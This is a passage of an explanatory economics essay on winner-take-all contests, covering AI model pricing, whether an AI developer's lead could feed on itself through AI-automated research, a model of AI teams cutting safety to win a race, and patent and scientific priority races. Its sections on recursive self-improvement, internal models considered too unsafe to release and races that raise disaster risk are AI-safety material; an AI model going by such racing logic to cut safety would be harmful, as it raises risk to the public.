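Gabaix and Landier's explanation of executive pay could account for an offer of this size without an extraordinary gap in ability. At a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, a researcher whose work raises revenue by 0.1% brings in $68 million a year. The same researcher would bring in $680,000 at a company one-hundredth the size. Copying adds to the effect because every customer uses a copy of the finished model and so benefits from any improvement in its training.

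A few famous offers cannot establish that this is the reason. A proper test would measure how much pay falls from the best researcher to the hundredth best, and how much their work differs. Meta may also have been paying to deprive a rival of researchers, or simply paying too much.

### What is left for small holders

Users have done best. How much they gained depends on what one measures.

| What the measure tracks | Source | Fall in price per year |
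|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023 | Demirer and colleagues | about 97% |
| Price for a given quality, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | 71% |
| Quality-adjusted price index, January 2024 to April 2026 | OECD | about 51% |
| Average price that customers actually paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | 17% |

*Annual rates for the first and third rows calculated from a thousandfold fall over two years and a fall of nearly 80% over 27 months.*

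The average price paid has fallen least because customers keep moving to better models. Their bills may even rise, since AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Still, a small company can buy the same model as a large one. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write, in a passage the blogger asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, that it needs only an account and a few lines of code. In Borghans and Groot's example of the two artists, competition from the weaker one also left buyers with much of the value. Open models now provide that competition, because anyone can download one, and in late 2025 at least ten companies were offering to run each of 14 such models.

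Small developers get much less. In 2025 the sixth to tenth largest developers on OpenRouter together had between 5% and 15% of tokens, and all those below the top ten shared a few percent. Some do well in a niche that larger companies neglect. For example, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes as having almost no commercial market.

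A small developer can also avoid the cost of training by selling access to someone else's open model. The number of companies that run models for customers grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and competition among them is strong. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a company that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.1% more tokens of the same model, so a lower price barely raises its revenue and can easily reduce its profit.

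Small developers' low sales do not by themselves show that they get less than their share, because most of them also spend little. Whether their sales are low relative to their spending depends on how much capability money buys. In the demand formula, an extra quarter of a unit of capability doubles a model's sales. If doubling the budget buys exactly that much, sales are proportional to spending, as in a contest with r = 1. If it buys half a unit, sales roughly quadruple, which corresponds to r = 2, and a small developer facing a large one gets far less than its share. If it buys an eighth of a unit, r is 0.5 and the small developer gets more than its share. The studies of OpenRouter show how strongly buyers reward quality, but none measures how much capability a larger budget buys, which is also needed to work out r.

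The fixed cost of training still excludes most small holders at the top of the market. A developer that cannot afford a competitive training run cannot expect to win a hundredth of the sales by spending a hundredth as much.

The OECD expects countries without a leading AI developer to gain from higher productivity and from more competition among the businesses that use AI, but to receive only a limited share of the profits from developing it. These countries also depend on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices, suffer an outage or offer their best models only to selected customers, and whose governments could restrict exports. Many languages still lack support in most models, so some countries get a worse product at the same price.

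Open models give a country some protection against losing access to a supplier's models, because it can keep using one it has downloaded if it has enough computing power. But on Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the best open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best proprietary one. A country unwilling to rely on Chinese models would have had to use Amazon's open model, which was about six months behind.

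## Could an early lead in AI become permanent?

The market-leading AI model has changed every few months, so a company that falls behind soon gets another chance. Those chances could run out if being ahead helped a company get further ahead. A developer whose AI did most of its research might build the next model sooner than its rivals, then use that model to work faster still. The contest would then resemble the urn with r above 1, in which one holder ends up with nearly everything.

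### How a lead could feed on itself

Better AI can speed up the research behind the next model by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the extreme case, in which progress keeps accelerating, an intelligence explosion. Rivals can use AI in their research too, so a rival that repeats each of the leader's steps three months later stays three months behind.

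A three-month lead matters more when progress is fast. If some measure of capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead puts a developer 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's AI eight times as capable.

Revenue can also widen a lead. A developer that earns more can buy more hardware for research or for serving more customers. Those customers help improve the model, because their completed and failed tasks show the developer where it goes wrong. A rival with fewer customers has less of this data to learn from.

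### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines these effects in a model of two competing economies, a leader and a follower. RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an economic lead that feedback widens until rivals can no longer contest it. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers at any task.

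It tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their technology, in how widely they use AI, in hardware and, in some versions, in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the economies are level. Once the head start has worn off, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology (x) and use (z) change at these rates:

dx/dt = λ_x x + βz

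dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. The two λ terms set how each gap affects its own growth. If λ_x is −0.14 and nothing else affects technology, the gap halves in five years, so a leader whose technology was twice as good as its rival's would then have technology only 1.4 times as good. If λ_x is 0.5 instead, the gap doubles every 1.4 years, and the same leader's technology would become 4 times, then 16 times, then 256 times as good in a little over four years.

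In Sytsma's runs, λ_z is always negative, and any lead grows if λ_x is positive. If both are negative, a lead still grows when

βρ > λ_x λ_z

Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and the feedback between technology and use is too weak to stop the economies from converging. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps grow even though each would close without that feedback.

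A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on building more. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, a lead grows if

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ)

where μ measures how strongly extra income increases hardware and λ_h is the effect of the hardware gap on its own growth. Suppose λ_x is −0.2 and λ_h is −0.25. If μ is 0.1, which represents a wartime effort costing about a tenth of national income, the lead grows when β is above 0.3. If μ is 0.003, which roughly matches world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, β would have to be above 16, and Sytsma allows it to be at most 1.

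Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which its technology, use of AI and hardware got a boost that later faded. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the rest.

| Head start | Economies converge, fast investment | Economies converge, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
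|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

*Shares of runs in Sytsma's model that converge or reach a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.*

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, because the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows. If the two economies start equal, a hundredfold gap leaves the follower with about 1% of their combined income. The leader could then spend a tenth of its income on hardware, which would be ten times the follower's entire income. In the remaining runs the economies also diverged, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

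Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ_x, meaning that better technology directly sped up its own improvement. They took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Investment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and feedback between technology and use drove the last two.

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger one combined tight controls on advanced chips with other limits on the leader's hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of those with it.

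### Why the results are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x) by design. A different range would have given different results. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λ_x reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, more than half of which converged. The result therefore depends mostly on whether λ_x is above zero, and the model cannot determine this because λ_x is one of its inputs.

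The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of the progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. Together these give 0.53 a year, which Sytsma rounds down.

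That figure better suits a leader that pulls away at a constant rate. But in the model, λ_x multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster and faster. At a constant rate of 0.5 a year, a leader whose technology started out twice as good would be 16 times as good after a little over four years. In the model, it would be 256 times as good. The top of the range may therefore be too high, although the sign of λ_x matters more than its exact size.

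There is no direct evidence for β or ρ either, and Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1. The model holds its parameters constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model could instead settle at a large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances, most trade and any loss of control over AI. Because it compares whole economies, it does not show whether one company would stay ahead. Companies in the leading economy could keep overtaking one another while that economy increased its lead.

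### How rivals could catch up

A follower has several ways to make λ_x negative. It can read published research, study a released product and avoid the leader's failed experiments. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. These methods help explain how developers of open models have stayed within months of the best proprietary ones.

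Catching up in capability may not be enough. In a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for building capable models cheaply. Such efficiency can close the capability gap but still leave the follower with fewer data centres and less use of AI across its economy.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, which is one reason companies offer them so much money. Their moves may matter less as AI does more of the research, because a rival that hires a researcher doesn't get the internal model the researcher worked with. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against assuming that the United States will keep its advantage in AI talent. It cites an estimate that by 2022 China produced over 35% of research publications in top journals, a larger share than the United States or the European Union.

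A chip shortage can slow the leader too, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments and a leader cannot buy chips that nobody has made yet. But a shortage helps followers only if it affects the leader at least as much as it affects them. In late November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules to limit Chinese access. Nvidia had already stopped selling them to China. Even so, some of its most advanced chips have reached Chinese data centres without export approval.

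Organisations also take time to put AI to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found faster ways to run them. Kapoor and his colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give followers strong models to build on.

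Slow adoption mainly weakens the feedback that runs through revenue and use. A hospital may need years to change how it works, while an AI company can give its own researchers a new model the day it finishes training. The feedback through research therefore depends more on whether AI can do the work than on how quickly customers adopt it. In Sytsma's model, a positive λ_x is enough for a lead to grow even if better technology does not widen use.

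### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI agents can yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved quickly, and tasks that require judgement about what is worth doing. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests.

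Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the testing organisation METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

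All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, so an error in it would weaken the forecasts considerably. The group's methods also give dates for a superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

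The group's record gives some reason for caution. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described how AI might develop over the next few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Yet if METR is right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario by November 2026.

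Anthropic has also measured how much of its own research its model Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI had taken over. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

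This rise in Claude's share of the work need not bring a similar rise in speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also saved time on the tasks it shared with people. Another weakness is that Claude graded its own company's use of Claude, though the same bias in both months would explain little of such a steep rise.

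Anthropic's lead also depends on how much AI helps its rivals, so neither estimate shows that Anthropic is pulling away. Suppose a developer starts three months ahead and works for a year at 1.7 times the old pace. If its rival still works at the old pace, the lead grows to more than 11 months of progress at that pace. If the rival works at 1.5 times the old pace, the lead grows to only about five months.

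### Models that outsiders cannot buy

A company can use its best model for research without selling it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models so powerful that many employees doubt they can be released safely. Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products or stop training stronger ones.

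Market data reveal little about such models, which have no price, no customers and usually no public test scores. Two companies could sell equally good models while one had a much better model in its laboratory. Sales figures can even mislead, because a company with limited computing power has to divide it between customers and research. It could lose market share by giving more of that power to its AI researchers.

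Keeping a model internal also makes it harder to copy, because rivals cannot train on its answers. Spies or departing employees could still reveal how it works. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A company that keeps its model internal also gives up the revenue from selling it and whatever it would have learned from customers, so the gains from faster research would have to make up for both losses.

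Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company to check such figures. If its rivals published comparable figures, outsiders could judge much better whether a lead in research was growing.

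### What happens when teams expect the winner to take everything

The belief that first place is worth everything can change how teams behave, even if no lead turns out to be permanent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

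In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a team gets nothing unless it wins. Enmity can also represent the share of the prize that a loser misses. If losers keep half the value because they can buy the winner's products or share in its discoveries, e is 0.5.

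Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is se/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

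| Number of teams | What each team knows | Chance of disaster if losers get nothing (e = 1) | Chance of disaster if losers keep half (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | Only its own capability | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 45% |

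*Calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.*

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in all these cases. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the top team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, but can take every safety precaution if its lead is at least e. When skill matters little and losers keep much of the value, the race can be less dangerous if capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

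When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also make the race safer. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The model has a single race with a clear finish, while real developers release one AI model after another and can change their safety measures as they go. Sytsma also finds that the first to finish does not always take everything, since an early leader sometimes loses its advantage or ends up only slightly richer. Even a decisive economic advantage, Sytsma says, need not be permanent. RAND describes another study in which the United States and China may each race for fear of the other, or may both hold back if the risks outweigh the benefits of being first.

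Teams choose how much risk to take based on what they believe about the prize, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the race between five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 20% if they expect losers to keep half the value. If losers would keep half but the teams expect them to get nothing, the chance rises to 60%.

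## Do patent races leave the runner-up with nothing?

Patent law comes close to awarding rights by rank. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed period. If two people independently invent the same thing, the patent normally goes to whoever files first, and the other needs permission to use their own invention.

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office. Bell received the patent and founded a famous company. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, write that people remember Gray, if at all, as the telephone inventor "who wasn't Bell".

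Until March 2013, American law favoured the first to invent rather than the first to file. An inventor who filed second could try to prove an earlier date of invention, but a formal dispute typically cost more than $650,000 in lawyers' fees, and in fiscal year 2007 only seven such disputes gave the patent to the second to file. In practice, inventors were already racing to file first. The new rule has exceptions. Someone who took the idea from another person has no right to the patent, and inventors who publish their own work have a year to file.

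### How much chance a research budget buys

The standard model of a patent race comes from Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*. Each firm spends an amount x at the start, which gives it a chance h(x) of making the discovery per unit of time. If h is 0.1 a year, a firm working alone takes ten years on average to make the discovery. Only the first firm to make it earns anything. Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market structure and innovation*, kept this assumption when they reformulated the model.

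Let a stand for the rivals' combined chance per year. The probability that nobody has made the discovery by time t is e^(−(h + a)t). Multiplying this by h and adding up over all future moments gives the firm's chance of being first:

∫₀^∞ h e^(−(h + a)t) dt = h / (h + a)

With n firms, firm i therefore wins with probability

p_i = h(x_i) / [h(x_1) + ... + h(x_n)]

If h is proportional to spending, this is equivalent to the lottery contest, as Baye and Hoppe described. Otherwise, the result depends on the shape of h. Loury lets h rise faster than spending at first, because a tiny laboratory achieves little, and more slowly later. A simple curve of this kind is h(x) = x²/(x² + K²), where K is the budget that gives the highest h per dollar.

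Suppose a small firm spends $10 million and its only rival spends $90 million.

| How spending affects the chance of discovery | Small firm's h per year | Rival's h per year | Small firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| With its square root | 0.32 | 0.95 | 25% |
| In proportion, after a fixed cost of $8 million | 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.4% |
| Loury's shape, most efficient budget $10 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 34% |
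| Loury's shape, most efficient budget $30 million | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Loury's shape, most efficient budget $60 million | 0.03 | 0.69 | 3.8% |

*Illustrative calculations for a small firm with 10% of total spending.*

The small firm gets more than its share whenever its chance of success per dollar, h(x)/x, is higher than its rival's. Small firms therefore do well in fields where a few people with good ideas can do the work, but not in fields that need a $60 million laboratory, even though luck still decides who finishes first there.

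Loury also found that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner. If small laboratories are inefficient and entry is free, firms keep entering until none expects a profit. Each firm's laboratory is then smaller than the most efficient size.

Firms' budgets depend partly on how easily they can raise money. A firm with a good project may not need its own cash if investors will lend to it, but investors cannot easily check how hard researchers are working. *The Role of Financing Constraints in Patent Races* models this problem and predicts that a firm is more likely to win if it has more cash and its rivals have less. Data on American pharmaceutical patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 support the prediction, but they don't show whether doubling a firm's money doubles its chance of winning.

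### When a small lead ends the race

A firm with a fair chance of winning may still decide not to compete. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a head start of any length can make a rival quit.

In the first model, two firms become more likely to make the discovery the longer they work on it. The patent would repay one firm's costs but not the costs of both. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only once a firm has enough experience. The leader is the first to reach the point where continuing makes sense even against a rival, and it will not quit after that. The follower hasn't reached that point, so it expects a loss and should leave. If it can foresee this, it saves money by leaving earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so it never starts.

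A follower can drop out of a patent race even when it might have had almost an even chance of making the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. The discouragement effect in tournaments, by contrast, makes weaker contestants try less hard.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, which means becoming the favourite rather than just winning by luck. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final design. However long a firm has already spent on a stage, it needs another two years on average to finish it. The first stage costs $22 million a year and the second $20 million. The firms' expected profits from continuing, ignoring interest, are as follows.

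| Position in the race | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Alone in the second stage | $60 million |
| Both firms in the second stage | $30 million each |
| In the first stage while the rival is in the second | a loss of $7 million |
| Both firms in the first stage | $8 million each |

*An illustration of Fudenberg and colleagues' two-stage race.*

Both firms start, because either could complete the first stage before the other. The firm that does has the second stage to itself, since the other would lose money by continuing.

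Now suppose one firm is a fifth of the size of the other, with a fifth of the costs and a fifth of the chance of success per year. If the race had only the second stage, the small firm would win one time in six, matching its share of the spending, and expect a profit of $10 million. In the two-stage race, it also has a one-in-six chance of completing the first stage before its rival. But the large firm would then stay in the race, because it could still expect to make money by trying to catch up, so the small firm's lead would be worth only about $18 million. A one-in-six chance of that doesn't cover the $7.3 million the small firm would spend on average in the first stage. It therefore stays out and gets nothing, even though its spending is as productive per dollar as its rival's.

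Secrecy can keep a follower in the race. In another model, Fudenberg and colleagues let firms observe each other's progress only after a delay, so the follower can get ahead before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks, the outcome approaches the one in which the follower quits immediately.

A leader may also cut its research spending. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's past research continues to improve its chances. The leader can then rely on what it already knows, while the follower often spends more to catch up. Gilbert concludes that leaders find it easiest to keep rivals out when experience is essential and discovery involves little luck.

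### When one competitor already owns the market

In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established company may have more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent, as in an all-pay auction.

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from its current product. If a newcomer patents a somewhat better one, competition lowers prices, and the newcomer earns $30 million while the monopolist earns $40 million. The newcomer will spend up to $30 million to get the patent. The monopolist will spend up to $60 million to keep its profit from falling from $100 million to $40 million, so it can outspend the newcomer. The same is true whenever the two firms together would earn less than a monopolist earns alone.

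Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that research doesn't guarantee a discovery. Suppose the new product would earn $150 million and make the old one worthless. A newcomer that develops it gains all of that, while the monopolist gains only $50 million by replacing its own product, unless a rival was about to replace it anyway. If no rival is close to success, the monopolist has less reason to hurry and invests less than the newcomer. But Gilbert notes that when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the monopolist can invest more than twice as much as the newcomer, even if discovery is uncertain.

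Another objection is that the original argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after the race, as Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell patents, newcomers that are better at research always win the race, though a monopolist still ends up with production.

In the example, the patent is worth $30 million to a newcomer that has to compete, but up to $60 million to the monopolist, so the newcomer can earn more by selling it than by using it. *Creative Destruction and Productive Preemption* (Norbäck, Persson and Svensson, 2011) presents a theoretical model in which better inventions are more likely to end up with established companies, through sale or licence. The paper's data cover patents granted to small firms and individuals. A small inventor may therefore profit from a patent even when it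 has little hope of winning the market.

### What losing applicants keep

Most race models assume that the loser gets nothing, and *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that winner-take-all races remain common in the theory. In practice, two firms working on the same problem usually produce designs that overlap only in part, and each applies for a patent on everything it has done. The first to file gets the overlap, and the second may still patent the rest of its own design.

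In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a method for detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter filed a partly overlapping application eight months later. The examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims because the earlier application already covered them, but both companies received patents.

Thompson and Kuhn searched American patent office records for patent races. The office keeps an application secret for 18 months by default, so a second firm can apply without knowing that it has already lost. They counted a race whenever an examiner refused claims in one application because another, filed less than 18 months earlier, described the same invention. By this definition, 10% to 11% of patents were in races. The share was nearly 16% in computing and about 5% in biotechnology.

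Of the firms that lost, 67% still received a patent, compared with about 88% of the winners. The losers' patents were narrower, though examiners also narrowed 91% of the winners' patents, because races tend to happen in crowded fields. Thompson and Kuhn (2019) summarise the difference as "winner takes more" in slides with the same title as the paper. They also report that losers waited longer for their patents and more often let them lapse by not paying renewal fees.

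A patent alone doesn't show that the loser kept much of value. The examiner may have refused the most profitable claims and allowed only minor ones. The study excludes firms that quit before applying, so it can't show how often a small lead makes a rival quit. But it shows that many firms continue until they have something to patent, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest models of pre-emption.

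Thompson and Kuhn then compared applications filed within six months of each other, when something as minor as a patent lawyer's illness might determine who filed first. Winners did 14% more related research afterwards than losers, and their new work stayed closer to the original invention. According to MIT Sloan's release on the published study, losers who don't abandon the invention have to "invent around" the winner's patent.

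The researchers found no effect of a single race on a company's total research spending or profit. The largest companies win and lose races in roughly equal numbers, so the effects mostly cancel out. A small firm with one important invention can't offset a loss this way. The evidence on companies comes mainly from large ones, because the researchers had financial data only for publicly listed firms, and firms in races filed about 50% more patents than patenting firms in general.

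Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that managers of leading technology firms respond to losing a race by pursuing more innovation than they would after winning. This need not contradict Thompson and Kuhn, because a company can abandon the losing invention and put more effort into others.

### Scientists who came second

Academic scientists also race to be first, though usually for recognition instead of a patent. A researcher is "scooped" when a rival publishes the same discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose by being scooped in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules.

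These scientists must deposit their results in a shared database before publication, and the database keeps them secret for several months. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had deposited the structure of the same or a very similar molecule before either result became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. In one, a team from the University of California, Irvine, deposited its results a week before a team from Leiden University. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prestigious journal and received 39.

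Across all the races, scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to lead to a publication. They were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Much of the citation gap came from the journals the papers appeared in, since citations to papers in the same journal differed by only about 4%.

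Scientists expected far worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that a competitor had published first.

| Outcome | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after a scoop | 67% | 85% |
| Fewer citations than the winner | 59% | 21% |

*Survey answers compared with Hill and Stein's data on structural biology.*

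A 59% penalty would leave the loser with about 29% of the combined citations. The difference matters because people act on the prize they expect, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race to build powerful AI. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists deposited their results two months faster in the most competitive protein races than for lower-priority proteins, and the work was significantly worse.

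Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing new structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. The penalty was 34% for newcomers, who had the least reputation, and 16% for experienced scientists.

Reputation also affected how a race divided the credit. When a well-known laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, it received 65% of the citations and the unknown laboratory received 35%. When the unknown laboratory won, it received only 46%, leaving 54% for the well-known laboratory in second place. Lacking a reputation could therefore hurt small holders more than finishing second.

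Even so, the reward is far from winner-take-all. At these rates, an unknown laboratory that beat well-known ones only one time in ten would still receive about 36% of the combined citations on average. That figure applies only to teams that had finished their work. The data exclude laboratories too small to solve the structure, and a team that learns of its defeat earlier has to decide whether to continue. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped before depositing took 1.4 years longer than those scooped afterwards, partly because they added new analysis to distinguish their papers from the winner's.

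The penalty for publishing second may also be larger in structural biology than in other fields. A second paper on the same protein adds less than a second study of an economic question, where methods differ. But repeating an experiment is useful, and a second proof of the same theorem may attract less attention, so the penalty could be larger in mathematics.

### Getting around a patent

Gilbert cites several studies which found that patents give weak protection in many industries. A rival can often achieve the same result by a different method. In medicine, a patent on one molecule may leave room for another that works on the same target. In 1987, lovastatin became the first statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, to be sold in the United States. Atorvastatin, sold as Lipitor, arrived almost ten years later, after several others, and became the world's best-selling drug. Being first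 did not secure the market for lovastatin, but Lipitor had a large company behind it, and one famous success doesn't show what followers usually earn.

Two manufacturers that need each other's patents can also cross-license them, meaning that each allows the other to use its inventions. Losing one race then does much less harm to a company that has won others. A small manufacturer with one patent has less to offer in exchange and may have to pay in cash. An inventor that makes no products doesn't need its rivals' patents and can simply charge for its own.

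Strong patents can help small inventors as well as hurt them. Suppose a new process saves $1 on every item produced. A firm that makes 10,000 items a year saves $10,000 by using it. If the firm can license the process to an industry that makes a million items a year, it could earn up to $1 million. Without a patent or some other way to prevent copying, only a large manufacturer could get that much value from the same idea.

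Patents also differ greatly in value. Gambardella and colleagues, cited by Thompson and Kuhn, estimate that about two thirds of patents were worth less than $650,000, the amount typically spent on a formal dispute over who invented first. For most patents, losing a race therefore costs less than contesting the result. The few valuable patents matter much more, and a small firm with only one or two patents probably won't own any of them. Even if it wins its share of races, it will usually end up with less than its share of the value.

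### Does AI change who wins?

Patent law still requires a human inventor. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind and not just a research plan. Examiners are to reject any claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) describe the guidance as changing the emphasis but not the law.

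An inventor who files for a patent abroad first can normally use that filing date for a later application in the United States. But the US patent office will not accept the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI tool as the only inventor. This rule could decide a close race between applicants in different countries, because a competitor who filed in the United States between the two dates could then move ahead.

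In Loury's model, AI that makes everyone's research ten times as fast leaves each firm's chance of winning unchanged, because every h rises by the same factor, but it makes near-ties more common. Suppose a firm files as soon as it makes a discovery. A rival with an h of 0.1 a year has a 14% chance of making the same discovery during the 18 months while the application is secret. If the rival's h rises to 1, the chance is 78%. More firms would then apply for patents on inventions that someone else had already claimed, and more of the reward would depend on how quickly they filed and how much the examiner let the second applicant claim.

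AI will change the odds if it helps some firms more than others. A company that keeps a better model for its own research would improve its odds, but AI could also help small firms by replacing equipment or specialist staff they cannot afford. In the example with an $8 million fixed cost, removing that cost for both firms would raise the small firm's chance of winning from 2.4% to 10%.

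## Does a lead in military technology decide conflicts?

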